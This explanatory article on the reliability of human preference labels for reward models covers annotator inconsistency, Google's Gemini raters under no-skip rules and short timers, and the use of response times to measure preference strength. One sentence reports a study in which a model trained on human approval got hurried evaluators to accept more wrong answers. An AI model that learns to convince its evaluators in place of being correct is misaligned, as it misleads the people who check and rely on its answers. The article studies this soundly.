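The classification also depends on their judgment of what people could plausibly care about. The strong link between content and type, which they present as support for the categories, follows partly from their own criteria. All 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar content were non-attitudes, but one criterion for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content.

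The annotators' circumstances may also explain some of the changes. PRISM participants took 70 minutes on average to complete a survey and all their conversations, so many repeat ratings were probably minutes apart, too close together for views to drift. But participants rated each answer alongside others, so a score could change because the other answers were different. A plain greeting might deserve 100 next to three clumsy replies and 50 next to three better ones, while the person's choice between any two of the replies might stay the same.

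Even a true non-attitude may do little damage to a reward model. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, about half the labels will favor each, and the Bradley–Terry formula will correctly give them equal scores. Non-attitudes do more damage when annotators without a preference all respond to the same irrelevant feature, such as the order of the answers, because the reward model then learns to reward that feature.

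Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on constructed preferences can be reasonable. In their view, someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably be trained on it. They object when the choice varies with something the model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the question.

Repeat tests can't detect an annotator who consistently applies the wrong standard. For example, an annotator might read "helpful" as "informative" when the developer wants to know which answer would best support a distressed user. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and checking whether particular groups respond to an item in unexpected ways.

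### Are consistent annotators better, or just stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that more consistent annotators in PluriHarms give higher harm ratings. They didn't measure consistency with repeated questions here. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the themes that all three assigned. For each person and theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

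inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme/expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

A ratio of 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Most annotators averaged below 1, and they didn't divide into reliable and unreliable groups.

Annotators with higher inconsistency ratios tended to give lower average harm ratings (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm labels towards leniency.

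But prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator should rate them differently. Someone who rates every prompt 100 looks perfectly consistent if we consider only the variance within a theme. Dividing that variance by the person's overall variance deals with this extreme case, since both are zero and the ratio is undefined, but it doesn't deal with less extreme cases.

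Suppose two annotators rank all the prompts in the same order and never change their minds. The strict one gives 100 to the most harmful 80% and 0 to the rest, while the lenient one gives 100 only to the most harmful 20%. Both have an overall variance of 0.8 × 0.2 × 100² = 1,600. If a theme's prompts all come from the more harmful half, the strict annotator rates them all 100, so the ratio is 0. The lenient one gives 100 to 40% of them, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 100² = 2,400 and the ratio is 1.5.

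The lenient annotator therefore looks more erratic than chance despite following a fixed rule. Themes with mild prompts would have the opposite effect, so the overall result depends on the mix of themes. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a test that separates this mechanical effect from real instability, so the correlation is weak evidence that lenient annotators are unreliable.

The same uncertainty affects their most prominent result, that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of annotators flipped the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to include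 flips from both filters.

The average ratings of the two halves differ by 13.2 points. The paper also gives this figure as the amount that filtering moves the average rating, but removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much.

Labels flip easily in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts. The dataset has no answer key to check whether the new labels are better. A developer who wants a cautious model might welcome the new labels, but should describe the filter as a choice to give stricter annotators more weight.

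Age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio. A few traits were statistically significant in some analyses, but their effects were too small to be useful for choosing or weighting annotators. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation, while lasting differences between annotators accounted for about 11%. Someone can rate one theme consistently and another erratically, so a single reliability weight per person would miss most of the variation.

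### Objections and an untested benefit

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over a large dataset won't remove the inconsistencies they found, because it removes only random errors and these are systematic. The reactor prompts are a possible example, but the paper's main evidence is the link between inconsistency and lenient ratings, which may be partly mechanical. They also argue that statistical models that allow for noisy annotators aren't enough, because extra noise parameters don't distinguish someone with no view from someone whose view depends on the wording, and these cases need different remedies. This second argument is stronger, because rewriting a question can help only when the view depends on the wording.

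Annotators might also have been inattentive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks. Li and colleagues excluded eight of their 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks. Such exclusions remove the least attentive people, but someone can pass all three checks and still skim a few of the 150 prompts. The median participant finished the ratings and a 60-question survey in 65 minutes.

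Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human preferences may matter less as developers train more models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but they expect safety training and personalization to keep relying on them. They also acknowledge that nobody has shown that removing inconsistent annotators, or giving their labels less weight, improves the reward model.

### Asking again after three days

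A planned retest avoids having to decide which prompts are equivalent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had originally called an answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". One would expect a difference in this direction, but the estimate is imprecise. Even if the 75 judgments were independent, the true repeat rate for "much better" choices could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points lower to 37 points higher than the rate for "slightly better" ones.

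The rate for slight preferences is close to 50%, but chance is lower than that because participants could also say that the answers were about the same. They did so in about 18% of the study's judgments, and moving from "slightly better" to a tie counts as a failure to repeat the choice. Someone answering at random, with ties at that rate, would repeat a preference about 41% of the time.

If we ignore ties, we'd expect people who pick their usual favorite 85% of the time to repeat 73.9% of their choices, and people who pick it 71% of the time to repeat 58.6%. In the Bradley–Terry model, these correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. The numbers are rough, but they suggest that a slight preference contains perhaps half as much information about the score gap as a strong one. The study instead discarded slight preferences before training and testing its reward model, leaving 291 pairs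 out of 673 with a preferred answer. This makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it also removes close comparisons that a reward model needs to learn from.

Participants judged answers to their own questions, and a language model had selected pairs with substantial differences, both of which favored consistency. Crowdworkers who compare similar answers to a stranger's prompt might repeat fewer choices. But someone's needs can change in three days, especially if they have already solved the problem they were asking about.

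People may be more consistent when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Repeating an exact rating on a five-point scale is harder than preferring the same answer twice, but 24 cases are too few for a firm comparison.

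Reversing the order of the answers is a useful precaution in any repeat test. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent unless the answers swap places, in which case every repeat choice will contradict the first.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to identify someone who answers almost at random but not to rank everyone else. An annotator who gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeated items could plausibly have a true self-agreement rate from 48% to 85%.

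Combining the repeats from all annotators would give more precise estimates for each subject and each level of preference strength. To compare individual annotators, a developer should give them the same repeated pairs, because an annotator who gets close pairs will change more answers than an equally careful one who gets easy pairs.

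## Google's contracted raters: shorter timers and no skipping

How well people judge answers also depends on how much time they are given and whether they are allowed to skip questions on subjects they don't know. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe changes to both for the contract workers who evaluate Gemini, Google's chatbot.

Google calls these workers raters and hires them through outside companies, including GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. The size of the workforce isn't public. The Nation (2025) cites someone who has worked with GlobalLogic's raters, who estimates that there are up to 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors. Many raters hold advanced degrees, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025).

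### The rule against skipping

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic had relayed a new instruction from Google to raters. Until then, raters were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge it. The new instruction, also quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were told to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the subject.

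According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, raters could still skip a prompt, but only if the full prompt or answer was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. A rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped a niche question about cardiology, but now had to rate the answer.

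The evidence that the rule exists is good because TechCrunch saw the text. There is much less evidence about its effects. One contractor objected in internal correspondence that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better. That is a sensible worry, but nobody has published a comparison of ratings from before and after the change.

In response, Google spokesperson Shira McNamara told TechCrunch that raters also give feedback on style and format, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help Google measure how well its systems are working. Google also told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were judging only what they understood.

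If Google uses the ratings only for measurement, they aren't preference labels in the sense of reward-model training data. They can still affect the product, because a company that measures two versions of a chatbot will usually release the one that scores better. The word "directly" also doesn't rule out indirect uses, such as using the ratings to train an automatic rater whose scores then guide a model's training. The statement covers only ratings, but HR Grapevine reports that the contractors also edited and rewrote answers.

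Google pointed to another safeguard, its FACTS Grounding benchmark, which checks whether answers accurately reflect the material supplied with the question. The benchmark can't catch a wrong dose in an answer given without any such material, a mistake that a cardiologist would notice but most raters would miss.

### What happens to the data

When raters can skip prompts, the ones they skip are mostly specialist. Unless someone qualified rates them instead, the developer learns least about the subjects in which mistakes are hardest to spot. The ratings may also overstate accuracy. If a chatbot answers 90% of general questions correctly but only 60% of specialist ones, and a tenth of all questions are specialist, its overall accuracy is 87%, but ratings that leave out the specialist questions would put it at 90%.

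When raters can't skip tasks, they also have to label subjects they don't know well. Those labels are less accurate, but they barely lower overall accuracy. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers, 100 of them on specialist subjects, and pick the better answer in 85% of the general pairs and 60% of the specialist ones. Their overall accuracy is 82.5%, so a manager who checks a random sample will see a drop of only 2.5 percentage points, although 40% of the specialist labels are wrong.

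The harm from the extra labels depends on how raters guess. If a pair of answers to a specialist question gets 100 labels, 25 from specialists who are right 90% of the time and 75 from raters who guess at random, about 60 will favor the better answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split gives a score gap of 0.4, while the specialists' labels alone would give 2.2. A reward model trained on all the labels would still rank the two answers correctly, but it would greatly understate the difference between them.

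In practice, raters who don't know a subject are more likely to go by how confident an answer sounds. If all 75 choose the more confident answer and it is the worse one, only about 22 or 23 labels will favor the better answer, and the reward model will score the worse answer 1.2 higher. Collecting more labels from the same people would then make the developer more certain of the mistake.

Guesses also weaken ratings used only to measure quality. Suppose people who know the subject would prefer a new version of the chatbot on 60% of specialist prompts. If half the ratings are random guesses, the observed figure falls to 55%. The lead over 50% is then half as large, so the company needs about four times as many ratings to detect it.

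The note that raters must add makes these problems fixable, because without it a guess looks identical to an expert's judgment. If the note is in a form that a program can filter, an analyst can set the guesses aside and recover the specialists' 90%. But this depends on raters recognizing what they don't know. Someone who has never heard of a dangerous drug interaction has no reason to flag an answer that fails to mention it. OpenAI's instruction to skip unfamiliar items during the InstructGPT project had the same weakness.

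Skipping has the same weakness, and raters also skip for other reasons. In 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than 60% reported that they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. A company that counts skips to find out which subjects its raters don't know would therefore also be counting tasks they skipped for lack of time.

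Google's defense that raters can judge style without expertise is reasonable if the raters answer a separate question about style, of the kind Coyne recommends. If they give only an overall score, a readable answer with a dangerous error may score well.

A developer can also avoid choosing between skips and guesses by sending specialist prompts to specialists. Some specialists already work as raters, but hiring them improves the labels only if they receive questions they know about. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in specific areas of biology, but that people with and without advanced degrees did the same work on all but one task. This is one account, and the worker's employer isn't named, so it can't establish how GlobalLogic assigns tasks.

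### How much checking fits on the timer

In September 2025, the Guardian reported that the time limit on some of GlobalLogic's tasks had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and Wired reported five-minute timers. These figures come from workers rather than published guidelines, so they are less certain than the text of the skip rule. They also emerged during a labor dispute. HR Grapevine reported the same month that more than 200 contractors had lost their jobs, in what workers alleged was an attempt to silence protests over pay and conditions. Workers in a dispute may have a motive to describe the job at its worst, although they do see the timers firsthand.

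A worker for Digitive, a subcontractor that supplies GlobalLogic with staff for Google projects, also supported the shortest figure, telling AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers had five minutes for each fact-checking task and that managers closely monitored the time. A second Digitive worker recalled the person in charge of Google's rating projects warning staff to reduce their times or lose their jobs. The journalists and the union may have spoken to some of the same people, since both reports concern the same group of contractors.

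In the wider survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of these felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The organizers advertised the survey on social media and through worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. The results show that the complaint is common among workers at several companies, but not what share of all raters would make it.

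Even before Gemini, Google expected only modest checking from raters. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, allowed raters to judge some answers from what they already knew or from a quick web search, with the note "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to assess Bard's recommended doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine.

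At 240 words a minute, a rater would need a little over four minutes to read two 500-word answers. Under the reported limits, that would leave about 26 minutes for checking with a 30-minute timer, 11 minutes with a 15-minute timer and 50 seconds with a five-minute timer. Halving the limit from 30 to 15 minutes would therefore cut the time for checking by more than half.

Suppose the answers contain 20 factual claims in total, one of which is false and makes its answer the worse one. Checking a claim takes two minutes. The rater knows nothing about the subject, checks claims in random order, and tosses a coin to choose an answer if they don't find the false one.

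| Timer | Time left after reading | Claims checked | Chance of finding the error | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 26 minutes | 12 | 60% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 50 seconds | 0 | 0% | 50% |

A specialist who can assess 15 of the 20 claims from memory would do much better. With a 15-minute timer, the specialist can check the other five and always finds the error. With five minutes, the specialist still finds it 75% of the time and gives the correct label 88% of the time. Expertise can thus replace much of the checking time, which raters without it need most. A company that stops raters from skipping unfamiliar subjects and also shortens their timers removes both protections against missing an error.

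The example assumes the tasks stayed the same when the timers changed, which the reports don't establish. If the five-minute tasks have two 150-word answers, reading takes 75 seconds and leaves almost four minutes, enough for one or two checks. Raters who look up the most suspicious claims first will also find more errors than those who pick at random.

The effect of a timer also depends on what happens when it runs out, and workers described several arrangements to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Raters who only have to meet a time on average can work quickly on easy items and take longer on hard ones, but under a limit on paid time, every extra minute of checking is unpaid. A worker at Telus, another company that supplies raters, described having five paid minutes to review a YouTube video that might last three hours. A former worker at Outlier, a platform for AI training work, said tasks there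 could expire, and the worker then lost both the work and the pay. Expired tasks also bias the data, because the missing labels are those from the hardest items and the most thorough workers.

AI training workers outside Google's contractors have faced similar conditions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an account of better-paid AI training work, describes a communications specialist on a project for an unnamed AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for assignments that ran over.

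### Experiments that varied the time

An experiment is needed to test whether short limits lower accuracy in the way the arithmetic suggests they could. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes for a task that took pilot participants about 20 minutes without a limit. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had contaminated. They read seven documents of varying quality, including a government brochure and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some also had access to a chatbot for all or part of the time.

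Among people without the chatbot, those with 30 minutes scored about twice as high on the essay as those with 10 minutes (5.8 versus 2.8 points). They also correctly judged documents' relevance, trustworthiness and position on the offer more often (45% versus 37%), and correctly answered more true-or-false questions about the facts (58% versus 50%).

Judging which sources to trust is close to what a rater does when checking an answer, so these results are relevant to factual comparisons. But tripling the time raised the share of correct source judgments by only 8 percentage points, and most people still got more than half of them wrong. Part of the gain may have come from people reading more of the documents, because the researchers counted an unread document as a wrong judgment. The essays improved more, but that gain is less relevant because raters don't need time to write.

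Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking differed only slightly between the groups, so asking hurried raters whether they had enough time to judge well may miss much of the loss.

Using a chatbot didn't make up for a lack of time either. Among people with 30 minutes, those who could use it throughout correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for those who worked alone. Zhi and colleagues suggest that people with constant access may have relied on the chatbot instead of forming their own view of the sources. A rater who uses one chatbot to check another's answer could make the same mistake, although the experiment didn't test this.

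How long people have to answer can also change the standard they apply. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues on how people decide whether someone has broken a rule. For example, a rule might ban shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, and someone with filthy bare feet does the opposite. One group had to answer within four seconds, and the other had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

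Both groups considered the wording and the purpose, but the delayed group gave more weight to the wording and less to the purpose. The effect of the wording on people's judgments was 0.48 in the fast group and 0.66 in the delayed group, while the effect of the purpose was 0.39 in the fast group and 0.24 in the delayed group. Neither group was wrong, since people can reasonably disagree about which should count for more. If annotators treat labeling guidelines the same way, changing the timer may change what the labels mean even when the instructions stay the same.

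The delay may not explain the whole difference, because the delayed group also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, which could itself draw attention to the wording. The experiment had no group without time constraints, so we can't tell which of the two groups behaved more like people under ordinary conditions.

The participants read the purpose of each rule in the question, whereas annotators often have to find out whether an answer serves a guideline's purpose. The result therefore isn't good evidence that hurried annotators will follow the spirit of their guidelines and patient ones the letter. Suppose a guideline favors answers that cite sources, so that users can verify them. An answer with a made-up citation satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose, and an annotator can discover this only by looking up the source, which a four-second limit would not allow.

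Developers can't use language models as stand-ins for hurried people to study the effects of time pressure. Nunes and colleagues told four models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds, though the instruction didn't affect how long the models spent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no significant change. Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus changed their judgments, but not as people did. For example, time pressure made people more likely to say a rule was broken when only its purpose was violated, but made Claude less likely to say so.

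### When a time limit does no harm

In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether documents were relevant to a search query, with and without time limits, and compared their answers with those of trained assessors. Time limits didn't lower the quality of the judgments and often improved it, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document. The limits may have kept workers focused on the task.

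Krishna and colleagues went further in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016). They showed workers a fast stream of items, such as images, and accepted that the workers would make mistakes. They inferred which items people had meant to select by showing the items to several people in different random orders and modeling their reaction times. The method was often about ten times as fast as conventional labeling with a majority vote.

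These findings apply best to preferences that people can form by looking at the answers, such as which of two short replies is friendlier or better formatted, because workers in both studies had everything they needed on the screen. A rater who has to check a dose or run code needs information that concentrating harder on the two answers won't supply. The corrections in the second study also wouldn't remove an error that every hurried rater makes, such as choosing the more confident explanation.

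Wen and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators working under a time limit accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained on human approval. They didn't vary the limit, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes more time would have prevented.

A developer could measure how time limits affect accuracy on its own tasks by randomly assigning raters to different limits and having them judge pairs with known correct answers. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 290 independent labels per limit. Testing limits of 5, 15 and 30 minutes would therefore take at most 242 hours of work, or about $3,600 at the median wage of $15 an hour in the union's survey. The developer would need more labels if each rater judged many pairs. It should also analyze factual questions separately from questions of style, since the two may need different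 amounts of time.

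## Response time as a measure of how strong a preference is

People often decide quickly even when they aren't hurried. An annotator comparing two translations into French can reject one at a glance if it is in Spanish, but needs longer to choose between two correct translations that differ slightly in tone. A fast label may therefore reflect a clear preference rather than carelessness. If fast labels usually do, developers can use response time, the time an annotator takes to give a label, to estimate how strong a preference is.

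Knowing how strong preferences are helps a reward model learn about pairs that nobody compared. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C. A single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is. Asking annotators to report strength takes extra effort, whereas a labeling website can record response times with almost none. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), standard preference datasets for language models don't yet include response times. MultiPref does include them.

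### The drift-diffusion model

Most research on response times uses the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. Someone comparing answers A and B starts with the evidence at zero. Each good point they notice about A moves the evidence up, and each good point about B moves it down. The evidence fluctuates randomly, but on average it moves at a rate v, the difference between the person's reward for A and their reward for B. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches +1/2 and B when it reaches −1/2, and the decision time is how long that takes.

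Two formulas follow:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−v))

mean decision time = tanh(v/2)/(2v)

The first is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the model adds a prediction about times without changing the prediction about choices. In the second, the function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The mean time is longest, at 0.25 units, when v is 0. The unit is arbitrary, and the table below uses 20 seconds.

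| Reward difference v | Chance of choosing A | Mean decision time | In seconds | Labels needed, choices only | Labels needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.245 | 4.9 | 17 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.151 | 3.0 | 88 | 27 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 1.7 | about 1,600 | 48 |

The last two columns show how many labels on the same pair are needed to estimate v with a standard error of 0.5. Together, the two formulas imply that v equals the average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) divided by twice the mean time, and the estimate from choices and times uses this relationship.

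Doubling v from 3 to 6 raises the chance of choosing A by less than 5 percentage points, because almost everyone already chooses A when v is 3. But it cuts the mean time by 45%, so times can still separate a strong preference from a very strong one. Times are nearly useless for measuring weak preferences. A v of 0.5 shortens the average decision by only 2% compared with complete indifference, even though choices already split 62 to 38.

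The model also gives a reason not to treat speed as a sign of error. *Learning Preferences and User Engagement Using Choice and Time Data* (2016) shows that if both barriers are equally far from the starting point, people take the same time on average to pick the worse answer in a given pair as to pick the better one. Across pairs, fast labels come mostly from the easy ones, on which people rarely make mistakes, so fast labels should be more accurate than slow ones if everyone really considers the answers.

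### Why real times are harder to interpret

Annotators differ in how much evidence they want before deciding. If a cautious person's barriers are twice as far away, a preference with v = 3 takes 0.33 units of time instead of 0.15, and the chance of choosing A rises from 95% to 99.8%. An analyst who assumed the same barriers for everyone would mistake this person's caution for a weak preference. Time limits, such as those Google's contracted raters described, would presumably lead people to set their barriers closer together.

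The recorded time also includes the time spent reading the answers and clicking, which researchers call non-decision time. If two answers take a minute to read, the total in the example above would be about 63.0 seconds for a strong preference and 61.7 seconds for a very strong one. That 1.3-second difference is smaller than the 1.8 seconds an annotator would save by reading 3% faster.

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) notes that its basic model predicts longer response times than people actually take when the two options are nearly equal in value. One plausible reason is that people who have thought for a while conclude that the choice hardly matters and pick something. If so, a moderately fast label could come from someone who gave up.

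### Training on choices and times together

Applying the formula for v directly requires the mean response time for each pair, which takes many labels on the same pair, but preference datasets usually have only one label per pair. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) therefore train a model to predict the mean time from the pair's content, and use its predictions to train the reward model.

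They place the barriers at ±1, which changes the units and makes the reward difference equal to the average choice divided by the mean time. The obvious training loss is then

(Y − r × t)²

where Y is +1 or −1 for the person's choice, r is the reward difference being learned and t is the predicted mean time. The weakness of this loss is that any error in t goes straight into r. If the predicted times are 10% too long and the true difference is 3, training will settle on 3/1.1, or about 2.73.

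Their robust version adds a correction:

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Here T is the time the person actually took, and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from choices alone. Suppose r₀ is 2.4, which is 20% too low, and t is again 10% too long. Training now settles on 2.95, less than 2% below the truth. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two original errors, so it is small if both are moderate. Statisticians call losses with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

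Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their method does about as well as it would if the true mean response time for every pair were known. They also show that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. Similarly, in the table above, the number of labels needed rises about 18-fold between v = 3 and v = 6 with choices alone, but less than twofold when response times are included.

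These guarantees hold if the drift-diffusion model is right and everyone has the same reward function. Sawarni and colleagues also assume in their main analysis that the barriers and the non-decision time are known. They argue that small errors in the non-decision time have little effect, but the errors may not be small when people are judging long text answers.

Their experiments don't test whether people behave as the model assumes. In the most realistic one, they used pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 computer-generated pictures. They scored the images with an existing reward model called PickScore, treated the scores as the true rewards, and simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. A neural network trained with the robust loss recovered the rewards more accurately than one trained on choices alone or with the simpler loss.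 This is good evidence that the mathematics works on complicated inputs, but the experiment didn't use the choices or response times of the people who originally compared the images.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies a related method to real decisions from an experiment on intertemporal choice, in which people choose between rewards at different dates. Response times improved predictions of people's choices and changed the estimates of their preferences. These options take seconds to read, so thinking probably makes up a much larger share of the recorded time than it does when someone compares two essays.

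### Learning a new person's preferences

Response times might also help a reward model adapt to someone who wasn't in the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that has to predict a new person's choices from a few examples of their labels, without further training.

Sun and colleagues analyze a simplified model that averages the features of a person's chosen answers, then uses one fixed conversion to estimate the person's preferences from those averages. But choices level off as preferences get stronger. Someone who likes brevity twice as much as another person doesn't choose the shorter answer twice as often, so a conversion that suits people with mild tastes is wrong for people with strong ones. They prove that this model will mispredict some new people even with unlimited examples. Dividing choices by response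 times removes the leveling-off, and the same simple conversion then works for everyone.

They describe adapting from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, which is too strong because their proof covers only one simple type of model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula that they assume, an ordinary logistic regression fitted to enough varied choices by the new person would recover that person's preferences. Response times make it possible to use fewer choices or a simpler model. The proof that response times help also relies on averaging the choices and times of many people with identical preferences, whom a developer would first have to find.

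In a simulation, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69.4% to 87.5% on people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% on people like those in the training data. Sun and colleagues also used real choices by 42 people between pairs of foods. Each person would receive one item, picked at random, from the pair they chose. With 16 examples from each new person, response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With four examples, they raised it only from 58.1% to 60.5%.

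Response times might also help find the average preference of a group whose members disagree. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A by 6 points and the other half prefer B by 2. The average favors A by 2 points, but about 56% of the labels will be for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a gap of only 0.2. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* presents a way to recover the average from choices and times without knowing who gave which label. The method assumes that all annotators have the same barriers. If the people who prefer B are also more cautious, their slower answers could make their preference look weaker than it is.

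### ResponseRank: comparing an annotator only with themselves

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids most of these assumptions. It uses only the order of response times and compares them only within groups where the comparison is fair, such as labels from one annotator. An annotator who is slow at everything therefore doesn't appear to have weak preferences, and a label that took ten minutes because of an interruption counts only as the slowest in its group.

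Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an anchor with a fixed score of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this ranking. The score of each comparison is s, the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings, the probability of the correct order is

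exp(s₁)/(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂)/(exp(s₂) + 1)

where s₁ belongs to the faster comparison and each 1 comes from the anchor, since exp(0) = 1.

If the reward model gives s₁ = 1.7 and s₂ = 0.5, the probability is 42%. Swapping the two values, so that the slower choice has the larger gap, lowers it to 17%. If the reward model instead favors the rejected answer in the faster comparison (s₁ = −1.7, with s₂ still 0.5), the probability is 4%. Training raises this probability, which pushes the model to agree with the choices and to give faster choices larger gaps. With only one comparison in a group, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix labels that have response times with labels that don't.

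Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on simulated annotators who worked at very different speeds. It needed 61% to 83% as much data as the standard method to reach the same performance. When the drift-diffusion model generated the times, ResponseRank raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7%. Sorting everyone's labels together instead of separating them by annotator lowered accuracy to 69.9%, well below the result from ignoring times.

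### The test on MultiPref

MultiPref allows a test with real annotators because it records the time spent on each comparison, the stated strength of each preference, and labels from four people. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per pair, trying each kind of information as the measure of strength. They repeated the training 30 times and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark that uses different prompts.

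| Measure of strength used in training | RewardBench 2 score | Change from choices alone |
|---|---|---|
| None (choices alone) | 52.6 | – |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | +0.6 |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |

Sorting by response time was no better than sorting at random. On held-out MultiPref pairs, sorting by response time scored 72.4% and random sorting scored 72.2%, both slightly above the 70.9% from choices alone. The standard method reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three, so the apparent gain did not come from the response times.

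The gain from stated strength could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues point out that annotators rated far more preferences as slight than as clear. A third of the comparisons therefore could not be ranked against one of different strength, and contributed only the annotator's choice. Ranking by stated strength still scored 5.5 points higher than ranking at random, which suggests that people's ratings contain information.

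Agreement between annotators gave the only clear improvement, but it doesn't measure how strongly one person feels. Four people can agree completely on A when each prefers it only mildly, and someone who disagrees with the majority may feel strongly. Kaufmann and colleagues' score also includes stated strength, because it counts a slight preference half as much as a clear one. Four clear votes for A give a score of 1, four slight votes give 0.5, and two clear votes on each side give 0.

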